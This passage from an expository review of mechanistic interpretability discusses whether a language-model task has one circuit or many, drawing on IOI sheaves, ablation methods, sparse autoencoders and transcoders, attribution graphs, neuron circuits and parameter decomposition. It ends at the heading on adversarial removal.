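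### What each explanation means for the division claim

If most overlap comes from superposition, the division claim is wrong about components but might be right about units smaller than components. Each task could have its own machinery, with many tasks' machinery packed into the same heads and MLP blocks. Researchers should then be able to remove one task's machinery and leave the others working, apart from interference. Finding that machinery would require a better way of dividing the model. Interference might also be one reason researchers can find several different circuits for the same task.

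If most overlap comes from reuse, no way of dividing the model into parts will give every task its own part. Anderson compares a hi-fi system, whose owner can replace the tape deck without affecting the radio, with a boom box, where changing a chip to improve the radio may also change how the tape player works. Removing a reused operation would harm every task that needs it, however precisely the researcher located it. Unlearning experiments can test this prediction.

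If tasks reuse the same machinery, we could still decompose a model meaningfully, but into operations such as "copy the attended word" or "find what followed last time". A task circuit would then describe which operations a task uses and how the model connects them. The circuits for IOI and Colored Objects would be similar, differing mainly in the middle step, and a researcher who had worked out the copying step for one would not have to work it out again for the other.

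## Whether a task has only one circuit

Researchers often write about "the IOI circuit", as if a task had one circuit and a good enough search would find it. Chen and colleagues tested this assumption by finding one circuit and then searching for another with different edges.

### Two IOI circuits that share 4% of their edges

They required each circuit to work with every edge outside it set to zero, so that average values and values from other prompts couldn't contribute to its output. They call a circuit that passes this test a sheaf.

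Yu, Niu and colleagues developed the search method, DiscoGP, in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024). It gives each edge an on–off switch and adjusts all the switches together by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights. It looks for a setting in which few edges are on, those edges reproduce the model's answers, and the rest of the model does no better than chance. To find a different sheaf for the same task, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for switching on edges that an earlier sheaf used.

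They found these two sheaves for IOI in GPT-2 Small:

| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the sheaf alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the sheaf | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here is how often the right name gets a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would give 50%. Of the 2,351 edges that appear in either sheaf, 96 (4.1%) appear in both. On the other benchmarks Chen and colleagues tried, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5–11%, and every sheaf scored above 90%. When they collected twenty IOI sheaves, with an average accuracy of 99.6%, only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

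Two random sets of the same sizes as A and B would share about 46 edges, so 96 is roughly twice the chance level. Without the penalty, two searches that differed only in their random starting points found sheaves that overlapped by 18.5%, more than ten times the chance level. The search therefore favours certain edges unless the penalty pushes it away from them. Intersecting twenty sets also excludes edges that most runs find. If each run had an 80% chance of including a particular useful edge, that edge would have only a 1% chance of appearing in all twenty. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly share no edges, so even 11 shared edges are notable.

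A and B also differ much less in their nodes than in their edges. Each uses about 70% of the model's nodes, and these two sets of nodes overlap by 64%, so the two sheaves mostly connect the same nodes in different ways.

Other search methods give varying circuits too. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times on IOI, changing only the order in which it examined the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, of which 174 appeared in every run. With Edge Pruning, another method that learns switches, circuits could differ more when the definition of success was looser. Circuits that only had to favour the right name overlapped by as little as 0.06, while circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens overlapped by at least 0.34.

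### Three possible explanations

Several circuits for one task could mean quite different things about the model:

- **Redundant mechanisms.** The intact model has several complete ways of doing the task.
- **One mechanism, many descriptions.** The model does the task in one way but uses more edges than the task strictly needs, and each circuit is a different sufficient selection of them.
- **Artefacts of search.** A circuit does the task when everything else is off, but the intact model doesn't do it that way.

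If the model has redundant mechanisms for a task, a circuit can be a correct but incomplete account. If it has one mechanism that can be described in many ways, an explanation of what the circuit does may be right even though its exact list of edges is partly arbitrary. If the circuit is an artefact, the explanation is wrong.

Chen and colleagues argue for redundancy and say the different sheaves are already present and active when the model runs normally, but their ablation results make this doubtful.

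### Whether sheaf B works in the intact model

Removing sheaf A from the model deletes only the 96 of B's edges that the two share and leaves the other 1,193, or 93%. Accuracy still falls to 46%, although the model should get most answers right if B were a complete, independent way of doing IOI. Removing B likewise leaves 92% of A in place, and accuracy falls just as far. A and B each seem to be both sufficient and necessary, whereas two independent mechanisms would each be sufficient but not necessary.

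Perhaps B can't work without some of the 96 shared edges, in which case the two sheaves aren't independent because they depend on a common step. Or perhaps B works only when the rest of the model is inactive. For example, suppose three parts of the model contribute to the logit difference, where a adds 2, b adds 2 and c subtracts 3. The model answers correctly if the total is positive.

| Parts switched on | Total | Answer |
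|---|---|---|
| a, b and c (intact model) | +1 | Right |
| a alone | +2 | Right |
| b alone | +2 | Right |
| b and c (a removed) | −1 | Wrong |
| a and c (b removed) | −1 | Wrong |

In Chen and colleagues' results, two parts of the model, a and b, do not overlap. Each does the task when run alone, yet removing either one breaks the model. This happens because a third part, c, is also active in the intact model, and a and b are both needed to outweigh it. It would therefore be a mistake to count a and b as two mechanisms, since the model relies on their sum.

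The 46% needs careful interpretation, though, because the search optimizes for it. Yu and colleagues included a term that adjusts the switches until the model without the circuit gives equal probability to the possible answers. Sheaf A may therefore contain edges that the search chose because removing them destroys performance on the task, including general-purpose edges that any method of doing IOI would need. So the result doesn't prove that B is inactive in the intact model, but it does mean that the only evidence for B as a working mechanism comes from runs with 96% of the model's edges set to zero.

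A fairer test would find A without rewarding the collapse, remove only the edges B doesn't use, and replace their values with those from other prompts instead of zeros. If B is an independent mechanism, the model should still do the task.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Some redundancy in language models is well established. In GPT-2 Small, backup name mover heads take over when researchers ablate the regular ones. This is possible because later heads read from the residual stream, so removing an earlier head's output changes their input and can change what they do. Researchers have seen similar self-repair elsewhere, and they use the term "hydra effect" when another component takes over the function of an important head or layer that they ablated.

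Backup heads do little in normal operation, so although they show that a model can do a task another way after damage, they don't show that it normally does the task in two ways at once. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study that gives some evidence of parallel routes in an undamaged model. In Llama-2 7B, several pathways produced the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning, each using a different part of the text.

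Self-repair also complicates the fairer test of sheaf B. If the model still did IOI without A, B might have been working all along, or it might have become active only after A was removed. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare the activity of B's parts before and after the removal.

### Circuits whose errors cancel

Heavy ablation can make a circuit look better than it is. A circuit that leaves out two edges with opposite effects can score perfectly even if both matter in the intact model, because large errors can cancel. A sheaf leaves out more than 30,000 edges, so a search has a vast number of combinations in which errors could cancel.

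The remaining parts also receive abnormal inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion and measured whether it leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They took published circuits and made alternatives of the same size by exchanging some of the parts for others. For each pair of alternatives, they compared two results:

- the faithfulness score, based on how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the intact model's
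- the circuit's behaviour on new prompts, measured by how often it gave the same answer as the intact model, always with values from other prompts outside the circuit

On IOI, the faithfulness score calculated by replacing activations with zeros favoured the circuit with worse behaviour in 19.5% of pairs. In those pairs, the favoured circuit agreed with the model 15 percentage points less often than the other. When the replacements were values from other prompts, the score favoured the worse circuit in only 6.1% of pairs, and the average gap in agreement was under 3 points. On Greater-Than, the score based on zeros favoured the worse circuit in more than half of the pairs.

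These comparisons are somewhat biased against zeros, because Geng and colleagues' measure of good behaviour also uses values from other prompts. But the problem also occurs without zeros or artificial alternatives. Among circuits from four common discovery methods, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13–24% of pairs even with values from other prompts. Geng and colleagues then restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 persistent cases. This gave the better circuit the better score in 96 of them, which suggests that the abnormal inputs had contributed to the mistake.

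Yu and colleagues argue for setting ablated components to zero because average or swapped-in values can still carry traces of the original input, so a circuit may be getting help from outside. They report that well-known circuits from earlier work fell to near-chance accuracy when everything else was set to zero. This is a good argument for using zeros to test whether a circuit can do the task unaided, but it is less convincing as a way to study how the intact model does the task, because the intact model's components never run with almost all their inputs missing. One possible remedy is to let an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant parts to ablate, so that a circuit can't rely on one convenient combination.

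### An IOI circuit with three edges

The 11 edges common to all twenty IOI sheaves score over 90% on their own. Chen and colleagues searched within them and found a three-edge circuit with an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to an attention head in the second-to-last layer, and then to the output.

The middle edge feeds only the input that determines what the head copies. Nothing feeds the two inputs that determine where it attends, so its attention can't depend on the names and is probably spread evenly over the prompt. Wang and colleagues classified this head as one of two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the score of every name in the prompt will lower John's more. The circuit may therefore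 get the right answer by counting names, using a head that normally works against the right answer. If so, the circuit is an artefact of the search. This explanation is only an inference from the wiring, but researchers could test it with prompts that mention both names equally often.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
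| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. The sudden drop is odd, however, because the three edges form a chain. Removing any one edge already cuts the whole route, so removing another can't cut it further. The damage must come from other routes that use the same edges. An accuracy of 31% is also well below chance, which means the damaged model tends to pick the wrong name instead of merely lacking information.

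Chen and colleagues argue that the three core edges together look essential only because researchers treat IOI as a single task. When they removed all three from the IOI sheaves they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded all three from a new search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when they split IOI into its two name orders and searched for a circuit for each, they found accurate circuits without any of the three edges, using less than 3.5% of the model's edges.

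This fits the evidence that GPT-2 Small handles the two name orders differently. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. If the first of the two names is always the right answer, a circuit can score 100% by copying it, without detecting which name is repeated. The result may show only that this easier task doesn't need the three edges. Testing each circuit on the other name order would help, since *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that circuits found on one variant of IOI often fail on another.

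### Why many circuits should exist

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that a task should have many circuits. Suppose six edges add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 respectively to the logit difference. Three pairs of edges then each add a total of 7 (1 and 6, 2 and 5, 3 and 4), so three circuits have the same effect and share no edges. With thousands of edges, there are many more such coincidences.

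In the general version, each edge has a list of D effects, one for every output the researcher measures across all the prompts. The effect of a circuit is the sum of its edges' lists. Chen and colleagues divide the range of each output into bins of width δ. If no edge has an effect larger than B, circuits with s edges can fall into at most

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

different combinations of bins, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The number of ways to choose s edges from E is usually enormous. If it exceeds K, at least two circuits must fall into the same combination and so have nearly the same effect on every output. A stricter version of the count guarantees that two such circuits share few edges. If the model's preferred answer is far enough ahead of the alternatives, small differences in effect don't change any answers.

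The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The edges' effects add up, at least approximately. This is reasonable for small changes to the model, but a sheaf removes 96% of the edges.
- Both circuits stay close to the intact model. The counting shows only that two circuits agree with *each other*, and they could both be wrong. In the example, the pairs 1 and 4, and 2 and 3, both add up to 5, which is no use if the task needs 7. Chen and colleagues assume closeness to the model separately.
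- There are more circuits than combinations of bins. The proof counts one edge per component, which gives 156 in GPT-2 Small and fewer than 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. With 100 bins per output, measuring one output on each of 24 prompts already gives 10⁴⁸ combinations, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Similar prompts produce similar effects, so coincidences are probably much more common than the last calculation implies. The argument makes it plausible that a large model has many circuits for a task, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 Small does.

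Even if the argument is right, it doesn't support redundant mechanisms over a single one. In the example, the intact model adds up all six edges. The three pairs are different selections of terms from that one sum, which is consistent with one mechanism that has many descriptions.

### Networks small enough to check every circuit

Researchers can list every circuit in a very small network, rather than rely on a search that might miss some. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* does this for a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Eighty-five of its circuits computed XOR perfectly when run alone.

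The researchers then listed the ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. An interpretation was valid if the gate assigned to each neuron matched the neuron's activity. The circuits averaged 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In further experiments, no network had only one interpretation, and the median number per network rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

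Many of these interpretations hardly differ. In one example, two neurons in the first hidden layer compute NAND (off only when both inputs are on) and NOR (on only when both are off). A neuron in the next layer can be interpreted as computing either "NAND or NOR" or just "NAND". These are formally different algorithms, but their outputs would differ only if NOR were on while NAND was off. No input can produce that, so for this network they amount to two descriptions of one computation.

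The 85 circuits are stronger evidence against a single circuit, since they contain different parts. But the test ran each one with the rest of the network removed, so it shows that each could compute XOR alone, but not that the trained network used 85 methods.

The researchers also found fewer interpretations when they trained a network on more logic gates at once, though the number stopped falling significantly after four gates. A language model has to do a huge number of tasks with the same parts, so it might similarly have fewer alternative interpretations for each task. But tiny networks may be a poor guide to large ones. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

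### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence that one mechanism can produce many circuits in a language model. In their task, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. It can do this by induction, whatever the words are. The researchers drew the words from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

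The circuits varied a lot between runs. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three runs for the same frequency band. But a circuit from one run was 99–102% as accurate on another run's data as on its own.

Circuits for different frequency bands were slightly less alike than circuits for the same band. To test whether the model handles rare and common words differently, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges specific to one band. The added edges were almost equally useful for all the words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point.

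Transfer between whole circuits was less even. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and tended to contain the edges of the circuits for common words, so the difference could come from how much ACDC pruned rather than from two different mechanisms.

The edges shared by all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model, while those shared by at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. As with Chen and colleagues' twenty sheaves, keeping only the edges found in every circuit can discard most of a mechanism if some of its edges can replace one another. The set shared by all five conditions also contained a disproportionate number of the attention heads known to carry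 out induction.

Scoring whole nodes instead of edges hides this variation. Suppose one circuit contains an edge from X to Y, and another contains an edge from X to Z. A node-based test keeps all of X's outgoing edges, so it restores the edge that each circuit lacks and can give both the same score. In the largest Pythia model, scoring nodes raised the accuracy of the strict core by 85 percentage points. Someone who used only that test would conclude that the core was almost complete and miss that different sets of edges could fill the gap.

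The researchers also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task where one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer". In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components, and the tests detected differences in both the circuits and their performance. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave similar results to the copying task.

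The researchers also replaced the model's internal state on one prompt with its state on a prompt from another frequency band. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. But the replacement worked best in the later layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. The result is therefore better evidence that the bands share a format for the answer than that they share all the earlier steps. The study also can't rule out specialised features inside a component, or performance differences smaller than about 1–3 percentage points.

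Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC is unstable and that several different circuits are sufficient for the copying task. They leave open whether the model also has redundant mechanisms. To find out, researchers would have to ablate several circuits separately and then together. If the mechanisms are redundant, the model should still copy correctly after each separate ablation and fail only when all the circuits are ablated together.

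## Dividing the model by features or neurons

Researchers could find the units the model computes with before studying any task, and then describe any behaviour as a path through those units. In the six-part model, they would list the parts first, and then answer "How does the model name capitals?" with "through a, b and c". Tasks would be questions about the model, so they would not have to correspond to parts of it. Researchers could also look up a single unit and see every behaviour that uses it.

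Dividing a model by features or neurons depends on finding good units. Neurons looked like poor candidates because many are polysemantic, so most researchers have trained a second network to find better units.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector from inside the model as a sum of a few directions taken from a long list, called a dictionary. For a vector x, it computes

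a = g(W_enc x + b), then x̂ = W_dec a + b′

where a holds one activation per feature and g sets most of them to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x while penalising the number of active features. Each feature therefore has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. In the SAEs that Li and Subramani used for Gemma 2 2B, each dictionary has 16,384 features for a vector of 2,304 numbers, and about 100 are active on a typical token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect such features to be interpretable: with so many available, there is less pressure to pack several meanings into one.

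An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder has the same form but reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so it can replace the block. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

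### A graph for one prompt

Swapping transcoders for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt and draw an attribution graph from it:

1. They run the original model and freeze its attention patterns and the factors that rescale its vectors.
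2. They replace the MLP blocks with features and add "error nodes" containing whatever the features failed to reconstruct. On this prompt, the output now matches the original exactly.
3. They calculate an edge from each active feature s to each later feature t, equal to s's activation times the weight from s to t.
4. They remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
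5. They group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".
6. They suppress or activate these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Freezing makes the edges into t sum to its total input. If s has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to t, it contributes 1.0. If another feature contributes 0.7 and an error node contributes −0.2, t receives 1.5 in total.

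Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to a prompt that asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both of these activate "say Austin" features. The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

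Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

A task circuit doesn't allow this kind of control. A list of the heads that matter for naming capitals doesn't identify which part represents Texas, so researchers can't use it to swap that part for another. The swap also shows that a feature found on one prompt can keep its role on another, although both prompts belong to the same task.

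Ameisen and colleagues have some evidence of wider use. From the weights between features, they found that "harmful requests" features receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. Features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from a "6 + 9" feature and a "7 + 8" feature, among others. A researcher who had only separate circuits for "36 + 59" and "27 + 48" would have to compare them to find this common structure.

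### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the extra network is necessary. They looked for subject–verb agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence patterns, such as "The secretaries near the cars" followed by "have" or "has". For each pattern, they ranked parts on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. A good circuit had to be sufficient and necessary for the model's preference for the right verb. To test sufficiency, they set all parts of the same kind outside the circuit to their averages.

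Two changes made neurons competitive with SAE features. First, Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP block's output, where the block's last matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Switching to activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this works because the block applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, which encourages meaningful directions to line up with neurons. The second change, ranking parts with RelP, closed the remaining gap.

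About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons were then enough for near-perfect scores on both tests. Neurons also remained competitive with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The connections were less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

They also repeated the Dallas example in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Automatic tracing returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

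The similar results across two models and two kinds of unit are encouraging, though Arora and colleagues already knew the six groups when they chose the 23 neurons. Their results don't contradict Li and Subramani's finding that few neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of neurons on each prompt, which is tens of thousands, and most of those may matter little. A few hundred could account for most of the model's behavior, especially on prompts as similar as those in the agreement task.

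*Circuit Tracing* instead reports that cross-layer and ordinary transcoders both clearly outperformed neurons in reconstruction and interpretability. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) partly explain the disagreement in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, about 50 per token, and trained a small linear correction to the result. The neurons then reproduced the model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

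Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are neurons, in the sense that a feature's encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same direction as a single neuron's. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features made up 58% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were rare in early layers.

Transcoders keep an advantage with narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then looked at the text that activated each one most strongly. The phrase appeared in the feature's text in 76% of cases and almost never in the neuron's. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as features, but the neurons' weaker activations mixed more meanings. Anyone building an index of neurons would therefore need to specify how active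 a neuron must be for its label to apply.

### Whether features make circuits more consistent

If features are the model's real units, circuits built from them might be as consistent as component circuits and as specific as neuron circuits. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B on the six tasks they had used before. Here they express the specificity gap as a percentage of the model's original accuracy on each task.

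| Parts | Average share of a prompt's circuit inside the task circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the improvement in consistency came from addition, where the share rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. Without addition, the averages were about 13% for features and 10% for neurons. Feature circuits were smaller, with an average of 226 parts against 2,242 for neuron circuits, which would make them easier to study. Dictionaries four times as large did not improve consistency on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them.

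Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top 10% of features for each individual prompt made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

Someone who treats tasks as queries could accept this. They would expect a prompt about Mary and a prompt about Sarah to involve different features, just as a Dallas prompt and an Oakland prompt do, but the same form of path, from a city to its state to the state's capital, should recur. That form only appears after someone has grouped "Texas" and "California" together as states. The individual features don't determine that grouping, so the right units have to be found when features are combined into supernodes rather than when the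 dictionary is learned.

The experiment may also understate how much the recurring features matter. When Li and Subramani ablated a feature, they kept the SAE's error term at its original value so that the model would otherwise run normally. The features left between 6% and 53% of the variation in the residual stream unexplained, depending on the layer, and any relevant information in that remainder survived the ablation. The experiment covered only one small model, and it tested only SAEs, not transcoders.

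### Dictionaries of different sizes

Features also depend on the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Each candidate was active in only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries had narrower features, an effect called feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases, so the general feature might stand for "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles".

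In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) give evidence that a larger SAE adds concepts a smaller one missed but also combines concepts the smaller one had. Training larger SAEs may therefore not lead to a complete list of the smallest concepts. When they inserted features from a large SAE into a smaller one, some replaced features it already had, but others improved its reconstruction, so the small dictionary had been incomplete. They then trained another SAE on the large SAE's decoder directions and found that many of the large SAE's features were combinations of features from a smaller SAE. A feature for Texan cities, for example, might break down into "Texas" and "city".

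The features a transcoder learns also depend partly on its random starting point. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in that starting point. With 32,000 features, about 94% of the features that matched a neuron had a close counterpart in the other run, compared with about 9% of the rest. With a million features, only about 1% of the features that didn't match a neuron had one. By changing the training, they could also turn many of the unstable features into combinations of a few neurons, with little loss in reconstruction accuracy. So researchers have considerable freedom in choosing the features that don't match neurons, much as they do in choosing prompts and scores for a task circuit.

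Defenders of features don't need a unique dictionary. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary's size to suit the purpose. Ameisen and colleagues expect interpretable concepts to exist at several levels of generality, so that a better method would keep "Texas", "state" and "place" side by side. Both replies fit the view that different decompositions serve different purposes, but accepting either one means giving up the stronger idea that a dictionary lists *the* parts of the model. Anyone who reports that two tasks share a feature therefore has to say which dictionary the feature came from.

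### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes affect later features, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. In the cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error averaged 21.7%, and it can be much higher on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model recognised the request as harmful. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports prompts on which ablating essentially all of the most active transcoder features left the output unchanged, and attributes this partly to information in the error term.

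The graphs also take attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues use the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not why an induction head attended to that word. The same gap would be serious for IOI, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. The older method, which uses whole attention heads as its units, captured that step.

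A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output through a different computation from the model's. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the model builds up the signal layer by layer, the graph misrepresents how the model computes it.

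Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their published cases as successes from that quarter. They treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test in the original model. The Sacramento swap was one such test, and its success supports the mechanism claim for particular steps on particular prompts.

### From prompt graphs to a graph of the model

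A million correct prompt graphs would still be a collection of single cases. Transcoders seem to offer a way out, because the weights between their features are the same on every prompt. But Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together. These weights are interference and have no effect on normal text. To filter them out, they adjust the weight V from feature i to feature j by how active the two are together:

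adjusted weight = V × (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

If V is 5 but features i and j are never active together, the adjusted weight is 0. If V is 0.5 and i has an activation of 2 whenever j is active, the adjusted weight is 1. This adjustment made many more connections interpretable, but it also removes real ones. If i always prevents j from activating, the two are never active together, so their connection gets a weight of 0.

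As a second remedy, Ameisen and colleagues studied fewer features at a time. When they kept the unadjusted weights but looked only at features active in two-digit addition, most connections made sense. This approach gave a general account of addition, but the researchers had to choose addition as the task first.

Most of the 2026 attempts to combine prompts have the same limitation:

- *ADAG* (2026), by the team behind the neuron circuits, traces a whole set of questions about state capitals, sorts the neurons into 64 clusters by their effects, and describes each cluster automatically.
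- *Circuit-Diff* (2026) pools each feature's scores across different phrasings of one fact. One of its two averages favours features that recur. A feature that scores 1 on all four phrasings gets 1, while one that scores 4 on a single phrasing and 0 on the others gets 0.25.
- *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) learns one graph of SAE features in GPT-2 Small from 8,551 sentences, but averages each feature over all the tokens in a sentence, which discards word order.

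These methods produce better task circuits, with features or neurons as parts, but they don't yet show how the circuits for different tasks fit together. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives some reason to think they can be merged. Its graphs for a concept such as toxicity differed at the edges from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random ones.

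Language models can now do the grouping that researchers did by hand, so scale is less of an obstacle than it was. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model the feature descriptions from each graph and asked it to form supernodes. It recovered the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. They then annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text without choosing a task in advance, which is closer to sampling the studied model's behaviour as a whole. But merging those graphs would require labels that mean the same thing in all of them. *Circuit Insights* (2025) tried to describe transcoder features from their weights alone, independently of any prompt, and obtained validated descriptions for only 25% to 59% of features, depending on the model.

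Another approach is to build the global graph during training. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a method that makes each pair of features either connected or unconnected, so nobody has to pick a threshold afterwards. The result would be a sparse graph that holds for every prompt, but it would describe the replacement model, and the original model's connections may be different.

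## Dividing the model by its weights

A transcoder is a substitute for part of a model, so its features may describe a computation that the model doesn't perform. Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the model's own weights. Some split the weights of a trained model, while others train a new model in which most weights are zero, so that there are fewer connections to separate.

### Splitting a matrix into pieces

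The matrix W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, which served both task A and task B, shows how the first approach works. Each term is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. W alone gives no reason to prefer this split to the second one, which mixed the two tasks' directions.

In parameter decomposition, the better of the two splits is the one that needs fewer terms for each input. When v₁ and v₂ are at right angles, this is the first split, because each task needs only one term from it but both terms from the second.

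Bushnaq and colleagues applied this idea to a whole language model, apart from the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, builds on attribution-based parameter decomposition and stochastic parameter decomposition, which researchers had tried mostly on toy models. It learns thousands of rank-one pieces by gradient descent, with four aims:

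- The pieces of each matrix add up to the original matrix. A remainder absorbs any difference, and training keeps it small.
- Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
- Anyone can remove the pieces an input doesn't need, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each piece does as little as possible.

*Paper Summary*, from Goodfire, the company behind most of this work, gives the example of a model whose weights store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If a prompt has nothing to do with Paris, it should be possible to remove that fact from the weights without changing the output.

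A second network, trained alongside the pieces, predicts which of them each token needs. It gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

s = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 can end up anywhere between fully on and fully off, and one with g = 0.3 can lose up to 70% of its strength. Training adjusts both the pieces and the importances so that the output stays the same whatever r is, while pushing the importances down.

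The fourth aim needs a separate penalty, because a rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated mechanisms. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces that did one job when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They therefore made the penalty slightly higher for one piece needed on half of all tokens than for two pieces combined, each needed on a quarter of tokens.

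### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

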